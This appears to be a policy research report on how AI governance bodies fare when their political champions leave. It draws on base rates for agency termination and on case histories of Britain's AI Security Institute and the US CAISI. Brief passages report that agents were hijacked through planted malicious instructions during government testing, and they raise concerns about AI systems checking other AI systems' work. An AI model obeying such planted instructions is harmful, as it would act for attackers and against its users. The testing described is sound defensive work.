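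Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, instead followed agencies from their creation. He used the US government's official manual to list 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, and found that 251 of them no longer existed by the end of 1997. That is 59%, although the article's figure is 62%.

The agencies still alive in 1997 make such data tricky. Dropping them would make agencies look too fragile, and treating them as permanent would make them look too safe. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use for patients who outlive a trial, solves this by counting each agency only for the years in which someone observed it. The quantity it estimates is the hazard rate, here the chance that an agency ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. Lewis used a Cox model, in which

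h(t) = h₀(t) · exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …).

The baseline hazard at age t is h₀(t), each x is a circumstance such as a war, and each β is the strength of its effect. Lewis was mainly interested in whether the president's party differed from the party in office when the agency was created. The β for this was 0.52, so an opposing president raised the hazard by about 67%. The standard error of 0.17 implies a 95% range of roughly 21% to 135%.

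The 67% increase is from a low base. Across the 6,550 agency-years in Lewis's data on 426 agencies, the average hazard was about 3.8% a year. An opposing president was in office for about 46% of those years. Ignoring the other variables, this implies a hazard of about 2.9% a year under a friendly president and 4.9% under an opposing one, or 11% and 18% over a four-year term. Most agencies therefore survive an opposing president's term, at least in name.

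Lewis estimated that an agency created when one party fully controlled the government was about 20% less likely to survive for ten years if the other party later took full control. Temporary agencies were also much more likely to end, and wars more than doubled the hazard of termination as presidents reorganized the government to fight them.

Agencies that Congress created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. Part of this difference is probably selection, since agencies created by statute usually start with more political support. Having a separate line in the budget, which Lewis used as a sign of an agency's size, did not clearly make an agency more likely to survive.

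Lewis counted an agency as terminated if it disappeared with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. A new name alone didn't count, and neither did moving a whole agency into a larger one. AISI has changed its name, moved department and altered its list of topics since 2023, so someone applying this rule strictly could count it as terminated even though its funding grew. An agency that keeps its name and address but does entirely different work would count as surviving, which is a more worrying error for a planner. Lewis also left out offices too small to be listed in the manual, which might exclude a small AI testing unit.

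### Programmes and executive orders

Programmes seem to be terminated less often than agencies. The main study of programmes, published by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell in 2010, covered all 2,059 federal programmes established between 1971 and 2003, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. Cuts, alterations and terminations were more common when a different party took control of Congress, and terminations jumped in Ronald Reagan's first year.

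The 1% yearly chance of termination that Patashnik quoted to Grossmann comes from this study. In the same interview, published by the Niskanen Center, he put the chance that a programme either ends or changes form at 4% to 5% a year during its first decade. These are round numbers from a conversation. Compounded over ten years, they imply that about 10% of programmes end and 34% to 40% either end or change form, so checking only whether a programme still exists would miss most of these changes.

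The gap between 1% for programmes and 3.8% for agencies is probably largely due to the studies tracking different things. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created the Surface Transportation Board to do the remaining work. Lewis would count that as a death, but anyone tracking funding and tasks would see much of the work continue. A champion who cares about AI testing rather than a particular institute should find the lower figure more relevant.

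About three quarters of executive orders have never been revoked, even though a president can revoke them alone. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders in his first year, Barack Obama revoked nine of Bush's in 2009, and Donald Trump revoked 11 of Obama's in 2017. Each predecessor had served eight years, so these were a small share of his orders.

Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, studies why some executive orders last longer than others. Her theory combines features that are fixed when the president signs the order with the political conditions that later presidents face. One problem in applying it to AI is that many of the revocations in her data are housekeeping. In 1986 Reagan revoked more than 360 orders at once, about 23% of all the revocations in her data, and the White House described them as obsolete or inactive. Her main effects weaken when that one order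 is excluded. The three quarters of orders that were not revoked are also misleading, because they include orders that served their purpose long ago and that no one has bothered to remove. The overall survival rate therefore can't be used to predict what will happen to a prominent AI order under a president who campaigned against it.

In an essay for Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, Thrower also noted a gap in her article, which had focused on constraints from outside the executive branch. Andrew Rudalevige, a political scientist who studies how agencies shape orders, had urged researchers to find out whether the way an order is drafted affects how long it lasts. An order that several departments helped to write may be more likely to have defenders after its sponsor leaves than one written by a single White House adviser.

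*Persistent unilateral action*, a newer formal model, offers a reason why unilateral action might outlast the president who took it. In the model, groups too weak to get a law passed turn to a sympathetic president, whose new policy then strengthens them and softens the opposition. This resembles Patashnik's argument about reforms that create their own defenders, but extends it to measures that never went through Congress. It would apply more to an AI order that paid for a new industry of outside auditors than to one that only called for reports from agencies.

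### Party, supporters and person

Nearly all of these figures measure changes of party. Lewis codes a successor from the same party as friendly to everything that came before. Under that coding, Burnham would count as friendly to all of Starmer's projects, including the digital ID scheme that Burnham scrapped within days.

Lewis also estimated the effect of a new administration, whatever its party, to capture presidents' habit of reorganising when they take office. This estimate comes closer to the effect of a new person. A new administration raised the hazard by about 25%, but the 95% range runs from a 7% fall to a 67% rise. If the true effect is near 25%, a change of person does some damage even without hostility, though less than a change of party.

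*Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel, 2009) studied decisions to keep or abandon military alliances, using data the three collected on whether each new leader relied on different domestic interests from the last one. This is a finer distinction than a change of leader or party, because two leaders of the same party can have different backers, and a new party can inherit many of the old one's. For AI agreements, the relevant backers might include technology companies, security agencies and unions. A planner could ask which of them the likely successor depends on, and whether they want the agreement to continue. That is probably more useful than asking which party will win, although it requires more judgement and leaves more room for wishful thinking.

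Even this measures the successor's incentives more than the loss of the champion. None of these studies follows initiatives whose sponsor left while the governing party, its supporters and the rest of the government stayed the same. They also leave out almost all champions below the top leaders, such as advisers, whose departures rarely appear in datasets of leaders even if they did most of the work on an initiative.

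### Base rates

Leaders' turnover is easier to measure. Berry and Fowler found that 27% of leaders in long-standing democracies are replaced each year, compared with 20% of US governors and 11% of chief executives of large American companies. At a constant 27% a year, a leader has about a 47% chance of leaving within two years. Because exits cluster around elections, the actual chance is lower for a leader who has just won one and higher for a leader about to face one. The data also include only the person who held office for most of each year, so they would omit Liz Truss, who was British prime minister for seven weeks in 2022.

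The table gives the most reasonable starting figures for a planner. The multipliers apply to the yearly rate for agencies, and the ranges are 95% intervals calculated from Lewis's standard errors.

| Event | Base rate | Source | Why it transfers imperfectly to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A democratic country's leader changes | 27% a year | Berry and Fowler | Covers heads of government only; ministers and advisers may leave at other rates, and a leader who loses interest still counts as in post |
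| A US governor changes | 20% a year | Berry and Fowler | The champion of a state AI law is often a legislator, whose career follows a different timetable |
| A US federal agency ends | About 3.8% a year | Calculated from Lewis | Counts some reorganisations as deaths and misses agencies that keep their name but change their purpose; data end in 1997 |
| The same, under a president from the other party | Multiply by 1.67 (range 1.2 to 2.3) | Lewis | Measures a change of party, which may matter less for AI testing if both parties want it |
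| The same, when a new administration arrives | Multiply by about 1.25 (range 0.9 to 1.7) | Lewis | Closest to a change of person, but imprecise and only about presidents |
| The same, if created by statute instead of executive action | Multiply by about 0.5 (range 0.4 to 0.6) | Lewis | Agencies that win a statute start with more support; a British majority government can repeal one more easily |
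| A US federal programme ends in its first decade | About 1% a year | Berry, Burden and Howell, as Patashnik quoted them to the Niskanen Center | Most programmes spend public money on identifiable recipients, who will defend them; AI testing has few |
| A US federal programme ends or changes form in its first decade | 4% to 5% a year | The same interview | Mixes helpful updates with harmful redirection, and AI bodies have to update often |

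## Case history: the United Kingdom from Sunak to Burnham

Base rates average over hundreds of bodies, few of which had anything to do with AI, so this section looks at a handful in Britain that did. Rishi Sunak left his successors AISI, the science and technology department (DSIT), a domestic agenda on AI safety, and an open question about binding rules for "frontier" (the most capable) models. All four have since been through two changes of prime minister, only the first of which changed the governing party.

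### From a taskforce to Bletchley

Sunak created DSIT in February 2023, about ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He wanted it to help make Britain a "science and technology superpower" by 2030, as Dunlop recalls in the Institute for Government commentary *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*. In March the government published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators. In April it announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. At that stage ministers wanted the taskforce to help Britain build and adopt these models as well as make them safe.

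The emphasis soon moved to extreme risks. On 24 May Sunak met the heads of leading AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic. In June he announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety, and Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the taskforce. In August Matt Clifford, a founder of the investment firm Entrepreneurs First, joined the government as Sunak's representative for the summit, according to The Stack. Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute in a speech on 26 October. The taskforce became the institute a week later, as the summit ended, and Hogarth remained chair.

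The UK government's launch announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, reports that the taskforce had spent four months building the first team inside a G7 government that could evaluate frontier models. AISI got priority access to a new public supercomputer, and Sunak committed to funding its work for the rest of the decade. None of this needed an act of Parliament, which is partly why Britain went from initial funding to a working institute in little more than six months.

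Sunak made some of the riskier decisions himself. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the summit, wrote in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that the prime minister made "a very big call" when he invited China. A week before the summit, the US vice-president had only just confirmed her attendance, and critics were attacking both the guest list and the focus on hypothetical dangers. Sunak responded with a major speech on AI instead of keeping his distance, as Gill (2023) observed in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, and a failed summit would have embarrassed him personally.

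In September 2025, when Sunak wanted to become a paid adviser to Anthropic, ACOBA wrote a letter calling him the summit's "driving force" but saying only that he had "announced the launch" of AISI. The committee was looking for conflicts of interest, so it had reason to record his involvement fully, although it relied partly on his own account. The letter is therefore better evidence of his personal part in the summit than in the design of AISI, which may owe as much to Hogarth and his staff as to Sunak.

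### How much depended on Sunak

ChatGPT had put AI on many governments' agendas by 2023, so some British response was likely under any prime minister. The United States announced its own safety institute in the same week as the Bletchley summit. But no other country was competing to host such a summit, and Martin thinks that without Bletchley there would have been no meeting. He also suggests that the summit led the United States to publish its AI policy when it did, so the American measures may be partly due to Sunak.

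Officials had worked on AI for years before Sunak took it up. Rachovitsa notes in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* that Britain helped found the Global Partnership on AI in 2020 and began working with the Council of Europe on AI that year. Sunak therefore had people who knew the subject, and without them he could hardly have held a summit five months after announcing it. But their earlier work was mostly about human rights and responsible use, and neither it nor the March white paper suggested that the state would set up a laboratory to test private companies' models.

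Sunak's motives probably included securing a legacy. Before the summit, Gill pointed out that Sunak had perhaps less than a year left in office. Afterwards, in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, Gill thought Sunak had "one eye on his legacy" and perhaps another on his future, and mentioned speculation about a job in Silicon Valley. Sunak later joined Anthropic, but ACOBA found no suggestion that he had acted in office with the job in mind. He had never met the company one-to-one as prime minister, and he said he would give the pay to charity.

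A leader who acts for a legacy is still a champion, so Sunak's motives matter here only for what they imply about whether another prime minister would have done the same. Gill also mentions a wish to show that Britain outside the EU could offer a more flexible alternative to EU rules. Any prime minister after Brexit would have shared that wish, so it makes Sunak look replaceable. The wish for a legacy explains why he wanted to do something memorable in 2023, but not why he chose AI safety, which Gill expected to win few votes. His own interests explain that choice better. He had studied at Stanford and invested in technology companies, and Nick Reiners, an analyst at Eurasia Group, told Nover in *From Sunak to Starmer* that the issue "animated him personally". Another prime minister in a hurry to leave a legacy could easily have picked a different issue.

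Keir Starmer's record gives a rough idea of what another prime minister would have done in Sunak's place. He inherited the same officials and dealt with the same companies, but showed much less interest in leading the world on AI safety. Scott Bade, also of Eurasia Group, had predicted in July 2024 that Starmer would keep Britain involved but that the effort would be "dialed down a peg or two". A rough guess is that, without Sunak, the chance of a British summit on AI safety in 2023 was perhaps one in ten, and the chance of some British testing body by 2026 was better than even. If those guesses are right, the summit depended heavily on Sunak, and more so than the existence of a testing body did.

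### What his successors inherited

| | When Sunak left, July 2024 | When Starmer left, July 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety agenda at home | A personal priority of the prime minister | Behind growth and the adoption of AI | A personal priority again, with a Cabinet committee under Burnham |
| AISI | A new unit in DSIT with £100 million until 2030 | A new name and £360 million in backing | In the Cabinet Office, with another £120 million promised |
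| DSIT | 17 months old | In place, with digital government added to its duties | Gone, with its work in three places |
| Binding rules on frontier models | None, and Sunak wanted none yet | None, though Labour had planned a bill | None, though ministers were seeking some new powers |

The agenda changed more than the people did. Clifford, who had helped prepare a summit on extreme risks for Sunak, wrote Starmer's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* of January 2025, which was mainly about investment and the use of AI in public services. Britain then refused to sign the declaration of the Paris summit in February. Sunak's priorities did not carry over to Starmer even though the same well-connected adviser served both. This suggests that the agenda depended much more on the prime minister than on the adviser.

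Clifford's exit is the closest parallel in this history to the deaths that Jones and Olken studied. He left at the end of July 2025 for "purely personal reasons", to spend more time with a sick relative, so his exit had nothing to do with how the policy was doing. The party, prime minister and technology secretary all stayed the same. The Stack reported that he had no obvious successor and quoted a Cambridge researcher who thought his exit showed "just how fragile the current architecture is".

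The plan nevertheless went ahead. In April 2026, nine months after Clifford left, the government launched its £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, which grew out of one of his proposals. However, he had announced his departure a week after the government's spending review allocated £2 billion to his plan and related work, including AISI. The plan could more easily do without him once it had the money, so his departure would have been a much better test of whether it needed him if he had left six months earlier.

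### The missing AI bill

Sunak relied on voluntary promises and never tried to pass a law on frontier models. The most important promise was the agreement at Bletchley that developers would let governments test new models before release. By May 2024, months after the agreement, AISI had been unable to get some developers' models for pre-release tests, according to a Commons committee report covered by Rowe in *MPs on AI*. Wired-Gov reports that the committee wanted the next government to name the companies that refused and to be ready to legislate if regulators turned out to lack powers.

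Labour came to power planning to legislate on AI. It was expected to announce an AI bill in the King's Speech of July 2024, in which the monarch reads out the government's legislative programme, but ministers pulled it at the last minute without giving a reason. According to press reports cited in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right*, DSIT wanted the bill to make companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and to turn AISI into an arm's-length body, one step removed from ministers. When the bill was dropped, AISI therefore also lost a chance at firmer legal footing.

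Nover collected several explanations for the retreat. One technology executive suspected that ministers didn't want to spoil their message about growth. Reiners pointed out that departments can bring only a limited number of bills in a session, and that AI was a lower priority than other subjects. The loss of a champion doesn't explain the retreat, because Starmer and Peter Kyle, his technology secretary, had only just taken office. Kyle later left the post, but the bill had already stalled by then.

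The delay then became the government's stated position. Narayan, by then the AI minister, told MPs in April 2026 that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This approach places far more of the duty on those who use a system, for example in hiring or medicine, than on the company that trains the underlying model. In a June debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), a member of the House of Lords was still calling for AI principles to have "a statutory footing".

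In the autumn, after American companies' AI agents had repeatedly attacked government websites, Narayan still refused to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that Narayan argued Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build one and its copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier model. John Buyers, an AI lawyer, told Tech Policy Press that this overstated the law. Copyright owners can sue a developer who copies their work without a licence, but that is not a ban on training. The argument also does not cover models trained abroad and used in Britain, which are the ones AISI mostly tests.

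Ministers were meanwhile seeking narrower powers. In October they proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the government inspect AI companies based anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026). In November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, went much further. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in Britain's protections, including the lack of a legal right to see models before release, a duty to report incidents and a power to stop a deployment. The committee wanted an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session and a new regulator separate from AISI, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.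 At the end of the month Burnham conceded that the existing approach might not always be enough, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight 'huge risks' of frontier AI* (2026), but he had not introduced such a bill.

Three prime ministers from two parties have governed without a law on frontier models. A champion's departure can't be the main reason, since the obstacles have outlasted every minister involved. Britain wants investment from the developers and relies on their goodwill for access to models, and a confrontation could jeopardise both. A champion might overcome this, but nobody in Downing Street has yet used much authority to try.

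### AISI under a new name

AISI was much less contentious, at least until it became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Rachovitsa sees the change as part of a sharp British turn away from safety. She says AISI now deals only with security risks and has replaced "societal impacts" with the vaguer "societal resilience" in its public material. Kyle, by contrast, told MPs in a written statement that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focused on" (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

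Kyle's version doesn't match the founding documents, and AISI's remit did get narrower. The 2023 launch announcement included "social harms like bias and misinformation" among the risks that AISI would explore, and it proposed tools to check developers' training data for bias.

But Rachovitsa's version is overstated, because AISI also kept the loss of human control over AI, the most speculative item on the original list. Ten days after the renaming, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a Commons committee that the risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. He also told AISI to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers release them openly.

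The narrowing also had support outside the Labour government. In 2024, while Sunak was still in office, a House of Lords committee called ministers' fears about human extinction exaggerated and asked for more attention to cyberattacks and other near-term security risks, as ITPro reported in *The UK government's AI goals are being stifled by 'apocalyptic concerns'*. A Conservative successor to Sunak might well have made a similar change.

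By December 2026 AISI had more money and more senior managers than under Sunak, but it still lacked legal powers. Its funding is hard to add up because announcements combine it with other spending. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes £500 million in the October budget for testing frontier AI, cyber defence, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. AISI's own share is probably the £120 million that The Straits Times reported. If that is in addition to the earlier £360 million, AISI's total funding is about £480 million, nearly five times the original figure.

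Rachovitsa describes AISI's staff as the world's largest team working on the science of AI safety. Hogarth also now shares the institute's leadership with Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who run it as directors, and with Jade Leung. In September, Leung became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to a new AI taskforce that supports the prime minister, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). That should make Hogarth's eventual departure less of a risk to AISI than it would have been in 2023.

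AISI still has no statutory basis and no power to compel developers to give it access to a model. The Commons committee called its work "invaluable" but warned that this work depends on attracting talented staff and on developers' cooperation. The committee also warned that AISI cannot make a developer act when the two disagree about a model's safety.

### Burnham abolishes DSIT

Burnham split up DSIT in July 2026. He moved science and innovation to an enlarged business department, digital government to the culture department, and AI strategy and AISI to the centre of government, around the prime minister and the Cabinet Office. He also promoted Narayan from a junior post to attend Cabinet, but not as a full Cabinet minister.

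The government argued that technology is part of every industry and public service, so a separate ministry would cut it off from the departments that have to use it. Ball quotes Angela Smith, the leader of the House of Lords, making this argument in a ministerial statement. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* adds that a large department with a powerful minister may win more money for science. AI in particular would benefit from being close to the prime minister. ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department* reports that Narayan called his promotion a sign of Burnham's "deep commitment". DSIT also had faults. Gavin Freeguard, formerly of the Institute for Government, wrote on social media that it suffered from low morale, constant restructuring and slow progress on important policies.

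Dunlop agrees that DSIT had struggled to get its way with other departments, but thinks Burnham should have given it the backing it needed. By 2026 it had got through the disruption of being created, and now similar disruption would begin in three departments. Such reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds once lost productivity is included. Industry estimates in Raconteur put the delay at about six months. Hogarth's and Clifford's criticisms are consistent with Dunlop's view, although both had worked with DSIT and had reasons to value it.

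The critics' most specific worry was who would be in charge. The AI minister now worked across two departments, neither of which ran the Government Digital Service or the government's own AI incubator. Tom Loosemore, who co-founded the digital service, noted that AI adoption had gone to the business department and AISI to a unit in Number 10. It was unclear how much of this Narayan would oversee from day to day.

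Events since then support each side on different points. Critics expected disruption, and there are small signs of it. In July MPs asked to meet AISI for an inquiry into AI and the workforce, and in September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that it had waited almost two months for a reply. At the end of November AISI's website still described it as part of DSIT. But AI safety has stayed on the government's agenda, despite fears that technology policy would fade from it. Burnham's decision four months later to set up a Cabinet committee on AI shows that the centre was paying attention, but it also suggests that the new structure needed more coordination than it first had.

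### Burnham takes up AI safety

Burnham came to office more concerned with the cost of living, regional government and social care than with AI safety. A Financial Times article quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* describes AI as "largely peripheral" for him in July. His interest grew in steps. In the early autumn he told his party's conference that he would put AI "centre stage" when Britain chaired the G20 group of large economies in 2027. In late November a cyberattack forced the work and pensions ministry to take services offline, and Burnham thought AI tools had helped the attackers. On 28 November he asked Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, what they were seeing in their research.

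The next day AISI's directors sent him a letter about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. They judged that this had come "a lot closer in recent months". According to an account by Inc. Russia, they drew on three years of AISI's own research and on data from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's researchers, for example, were each managing AI agents that did the equivalent of almost six eight-hour days of work a day, up from about half a day in January. If AI produces more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to let other AI systems check them, and mistakes could pass into the next generation of models. The directors admitted that they were highly uncertain and that much of the data came from the developers' own estimates.

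Burnham read out their main conclusion to a parliamentary committee on 30 November, as The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports. He also announced that he would chair the new Cabinet committee himself and seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at the G20. In three years, AISI had gone from needing a prime minister's attention to being able to help attract it. Theories of policy durability usually focus on defenders among voters and companies, but AISI seems to have gained a prime minister as a defender by giving him alarming information that he could not easily get elsewhere.

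The letter was one of several causes, and perhaps not the main one. Burnham had promised to act at the G20 two months before he received it, and the cyberattack would have pushed any prime minister to respond. He told MPs that AI had risen in importance since July with "unbelievable" speed. This looks like an example of Kingdon's problem stream. A string of failures opened a policy window, and AISI had an analysis ready.

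The revived agenda also depends on its own champion, Burnham, who chairs the committee and has tied the Compact to a summit in November 2027. He has about a one in four chance of leaving office by then, based on the 27% yearly turnover that Berry and Fowler found among leaders of long-standing democracies. Recent British history suggests a higher figure. AISI's next contribution will be a set of voluntary draft standards for monitoring frontier models and managing their risks, which a successor could ignore without repealing anything.

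### Why AISI lasted and DSIT didn't

Sunak created AISI and DSIT in 2023, neither had a statute of its own, and both survived Labour's victory in 2024. Burnham kept AISI but broke up DSIT, and part of that contrast comes from comparing a department with one of its teams. Dunlop notes that most of DSIT's functions went back to roughly where they had been before 2023, so much of its work continued under other ministers. Burnham could break up the department to show that he had different priorities and still keep every team he wanted.

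AISI's supporters most often attribute its survival to its staff's expertise. Very few governments employ people who can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and a minister who dispersed them would struggle to hire them back. But Ball reports that DSIT had also gathered civil servants with real expertise, and this did not save it. The difference may be that DSIT's experts could keep doing their jobs in a new department, whereas AISI's are useful mainly as a team. Expertise gave ministers a reason to move AISI intact, but it doesn't explain why they increased its budget almost fivefold.

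Access to unreleased models is a weaker explanation for why ministers kept AISI. If it were the reason, AISI's funding should have followed its access. But funding grew even though some developers had withheld models by May 2024, and ministers promised more in October 2026, weeks after AISI had lost access to some of the newest models. It regained that access only after work with the developers and the US government, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Funding may partly explain access, since a large and skilled team gives companies more reason to share their models.

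The security framing is a better explanation for AISI's later growth than for its initial survival. AISI survived the change of governing party in July 2024, seven months before Kyle renamed it. After that, the security label gave it partners in the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence who would lose something if it closed. A government that wants to talk mostly about economic growth can also fund work on cyberattacks and chemical weapons without seeming hostile to the AI industry. DSIT had no comparable defenders elsewhere in Whitehall, because the departments around it stood to gain staff and budgets if it was abolished.

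Cross-party support probably mattered most in 2024. The Commons committee that reported in May wanted tougher treatment of companies that refused to submit to AISI's tests, Labour's planned bill would have strengthened AISI, and no large party was campaigning against the institute. But DSIT had also survived that election and had many admirers in business and science, and Burnham abolished it without any change of party. Cross-party support protects a body much less from a leader who prefers a different arrangement than from partisan revenge.

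The simplest explanation is that successive prime ministers found AISI useful as AI became more capable, and would have gained little by closing it. It was cheap by government standards, it gave Britain standing abroad, and the incidents of 2026 made its work look more necessary. Its expertise and security label also made it easier to keep. On this view, Sunak's most lasting contribution was founding AISI before the demand for it was obvious, which gave it three years to recruit staff and build relationships with developers.

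One country's history can't settle whether AI governance initiatives depend on individual champions. AI advanced rapidly throughout the period, so the British case doesn't show how AISI would fare if the technology stalled or the public lost interest. Hogarth remained chair throughout, which makes it impossible to separate the institution's strength from his. A friendly successor also matters more in Britain than in a system with stronger checks on its leaders. Above all, neither Starmer nor Burnham tried to close AISI or cut its budget. Its American counterpart faced a harder test because it came under a president from the other party who had promised to undo his predecessor's AI policy.

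## Case history: officials and advisers in US federal AI policy

Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, hours after returning to the White House, and most of the officials who had worked on it left government at about the same time. Unlike British policy, American AI policy therefore faced a hostile successor and lost nearly all its champions at once. A year later, the advisers who had argued for leaving AI companies alone also left. Their departure is better evidence of how much policy depends on individuals, because the president who had appointed them and his party remained in power.

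### Biden's order and the people behind it

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, led the work across the White House. Ben Buchanan, an academic who had written about AI and cybersecurity, was the White House's special adviser on AI. Gina Raimondo ran the Commerce Department, which received many of the order's main tasks.

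The toughest provision used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents power over industry for national defence. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold almost no model had passed by then, had to tell the Commerce Department about its training plans, security and safety test results. The order also required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement agency, to write guidelines for testing models. Much of the rest had little to do with extreme risks. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, lists privacy, discrimination by algorithms, disruption to jobs and the government's own use of AI in its summary.

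Biden would probably have signed some order on AI without Reed, since the White House had already collected voluntary safety commitments from 15 companies and Congress was not close to passing a law. But a team with less technical knowledge might well have left out the reporting requirement, or failed to find a law that could support it.

Trump's revocation did not affect every part of the order equally.

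| Part of Biden's policy | What happened after January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Developers' duty to report on their largest models | Ended |
| Chief AI officers and risk checks for the government's own AI | Continued under instructions that Trump's budget office rewrote in April 2025 |
| NIST's testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | Testing of both companies' models went on in 2025 |
| Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | Trump told officials in May 2025 to revise or replace it |
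| Government assessment of models' dangerous abilities | Returned in a June 2026 order, as a voluntary scheme focused on cyberattacks |

The binding part of the policy was the easiest to remove. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but hadn't finished it when Biden left office, so Trump's officials had no rule to repeal. The testing agreements, by contrast, depended on the consent of two companies that still wanted them. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements left out some frontier developers and gave the public no right to see the results.

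It is hard to attribute any of this to the loss of Reed, Buchanan or Raimondo. If Kamala Harris had won the 2024 election and all three had resigned the next day, the order would very likely have survived, because its survival depended much more on a friendly president than on the officials who wrote it.

### A testing centre without a director

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in the week of the Bletchley summit and placed it inside NIST. Elizabeth Kelly, who had worked on the executive order as a White House adviser, became its director in February 2024 and left in February 2025. In June 2025, Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and presented the change as a break with censorship and regulation.

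CAISI went on testing models without her. In the summer of 2025, its staff found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them. In September, CAISI published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were about 12 times as likely to follow planted malicious instructions as agents built on American models. Lutnick's mandate still covered cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and gave more weight to foreign models. Much as at AISI in Britain, the name changed more than the daily work.

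Collin Burns, a machine-learning researcher who had worked at OpenAI, became director of CAISI in April 2026 and lost the job within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The centre still had no permanent director in November, according to an Associated Press investigation that La Nación published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. By then it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

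The director's job may have lost much of its authority before Fall took it. The Information reported that around April Lutnick had invited two White House officials to manage CAISI jointly. They were Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed that report in October, along with a plan to make three senior CAISI officials report to the two men. If the report is right, the short tenures were partly a result of a struggle over who controlled the centre, and not only of the lack of a champion.

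By November, former officials were telling the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Although Raman has the title, Kratsios and Cairncross seem to have much of the control. Critics fear that the White House will soften findings that embarrass the industry, while others hope that the arrangement will bring the centre more prominence and money. AISI's move to the Cabinet Office involves the same trade-off, except that AISI arrived there with a large budget and a chair who had been in post since 2023.

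CAISI is allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget according to La Nación. It has stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August members of Congress asked why. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether it still tests models, but some testing probably continues, because CNA reports that CAISI still has a part in the administration's scheme for testing models before deployment. On the evidence available, CAISI kept its core work intact through Kelly's exit and the change to a hostile governing party in 2025, then lost much of its independence and all of its public output in 2026, with no election in between.

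A statute might have made this harder by fixing the centre's tasks and requiring it to publish, although Congress would still have had to fund it every year. In 2024 Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, sponsored a bill to give the institute a permanent legal basis, and Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, led a similar bill in the House. Both bills passed committee, but neither became law.

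The Congressional Research Service describes two more recent proposals that address the testing itself. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment, and a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would set out security testing for frontier models. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. A large developer is an unusual defender of a body that tests it, but it can be a useful one. A company that must satisfy several governments may prefer one competent federal tester to many different ones.

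### The light-touch agenda

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became Trump's AI "czar" at the start of the second term, with Sriram Krishnan, another technology investor, as senior policy adviser. They wanted the government to help companies build AI quickly and otherwise not to interfere. This agenda was developed in a January 2025 order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, an AI Action Plan that July, and a national policy framework in March 2026. The framework, as summarised in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), opposed new regulatory bodies and would have overridden state AI laws.

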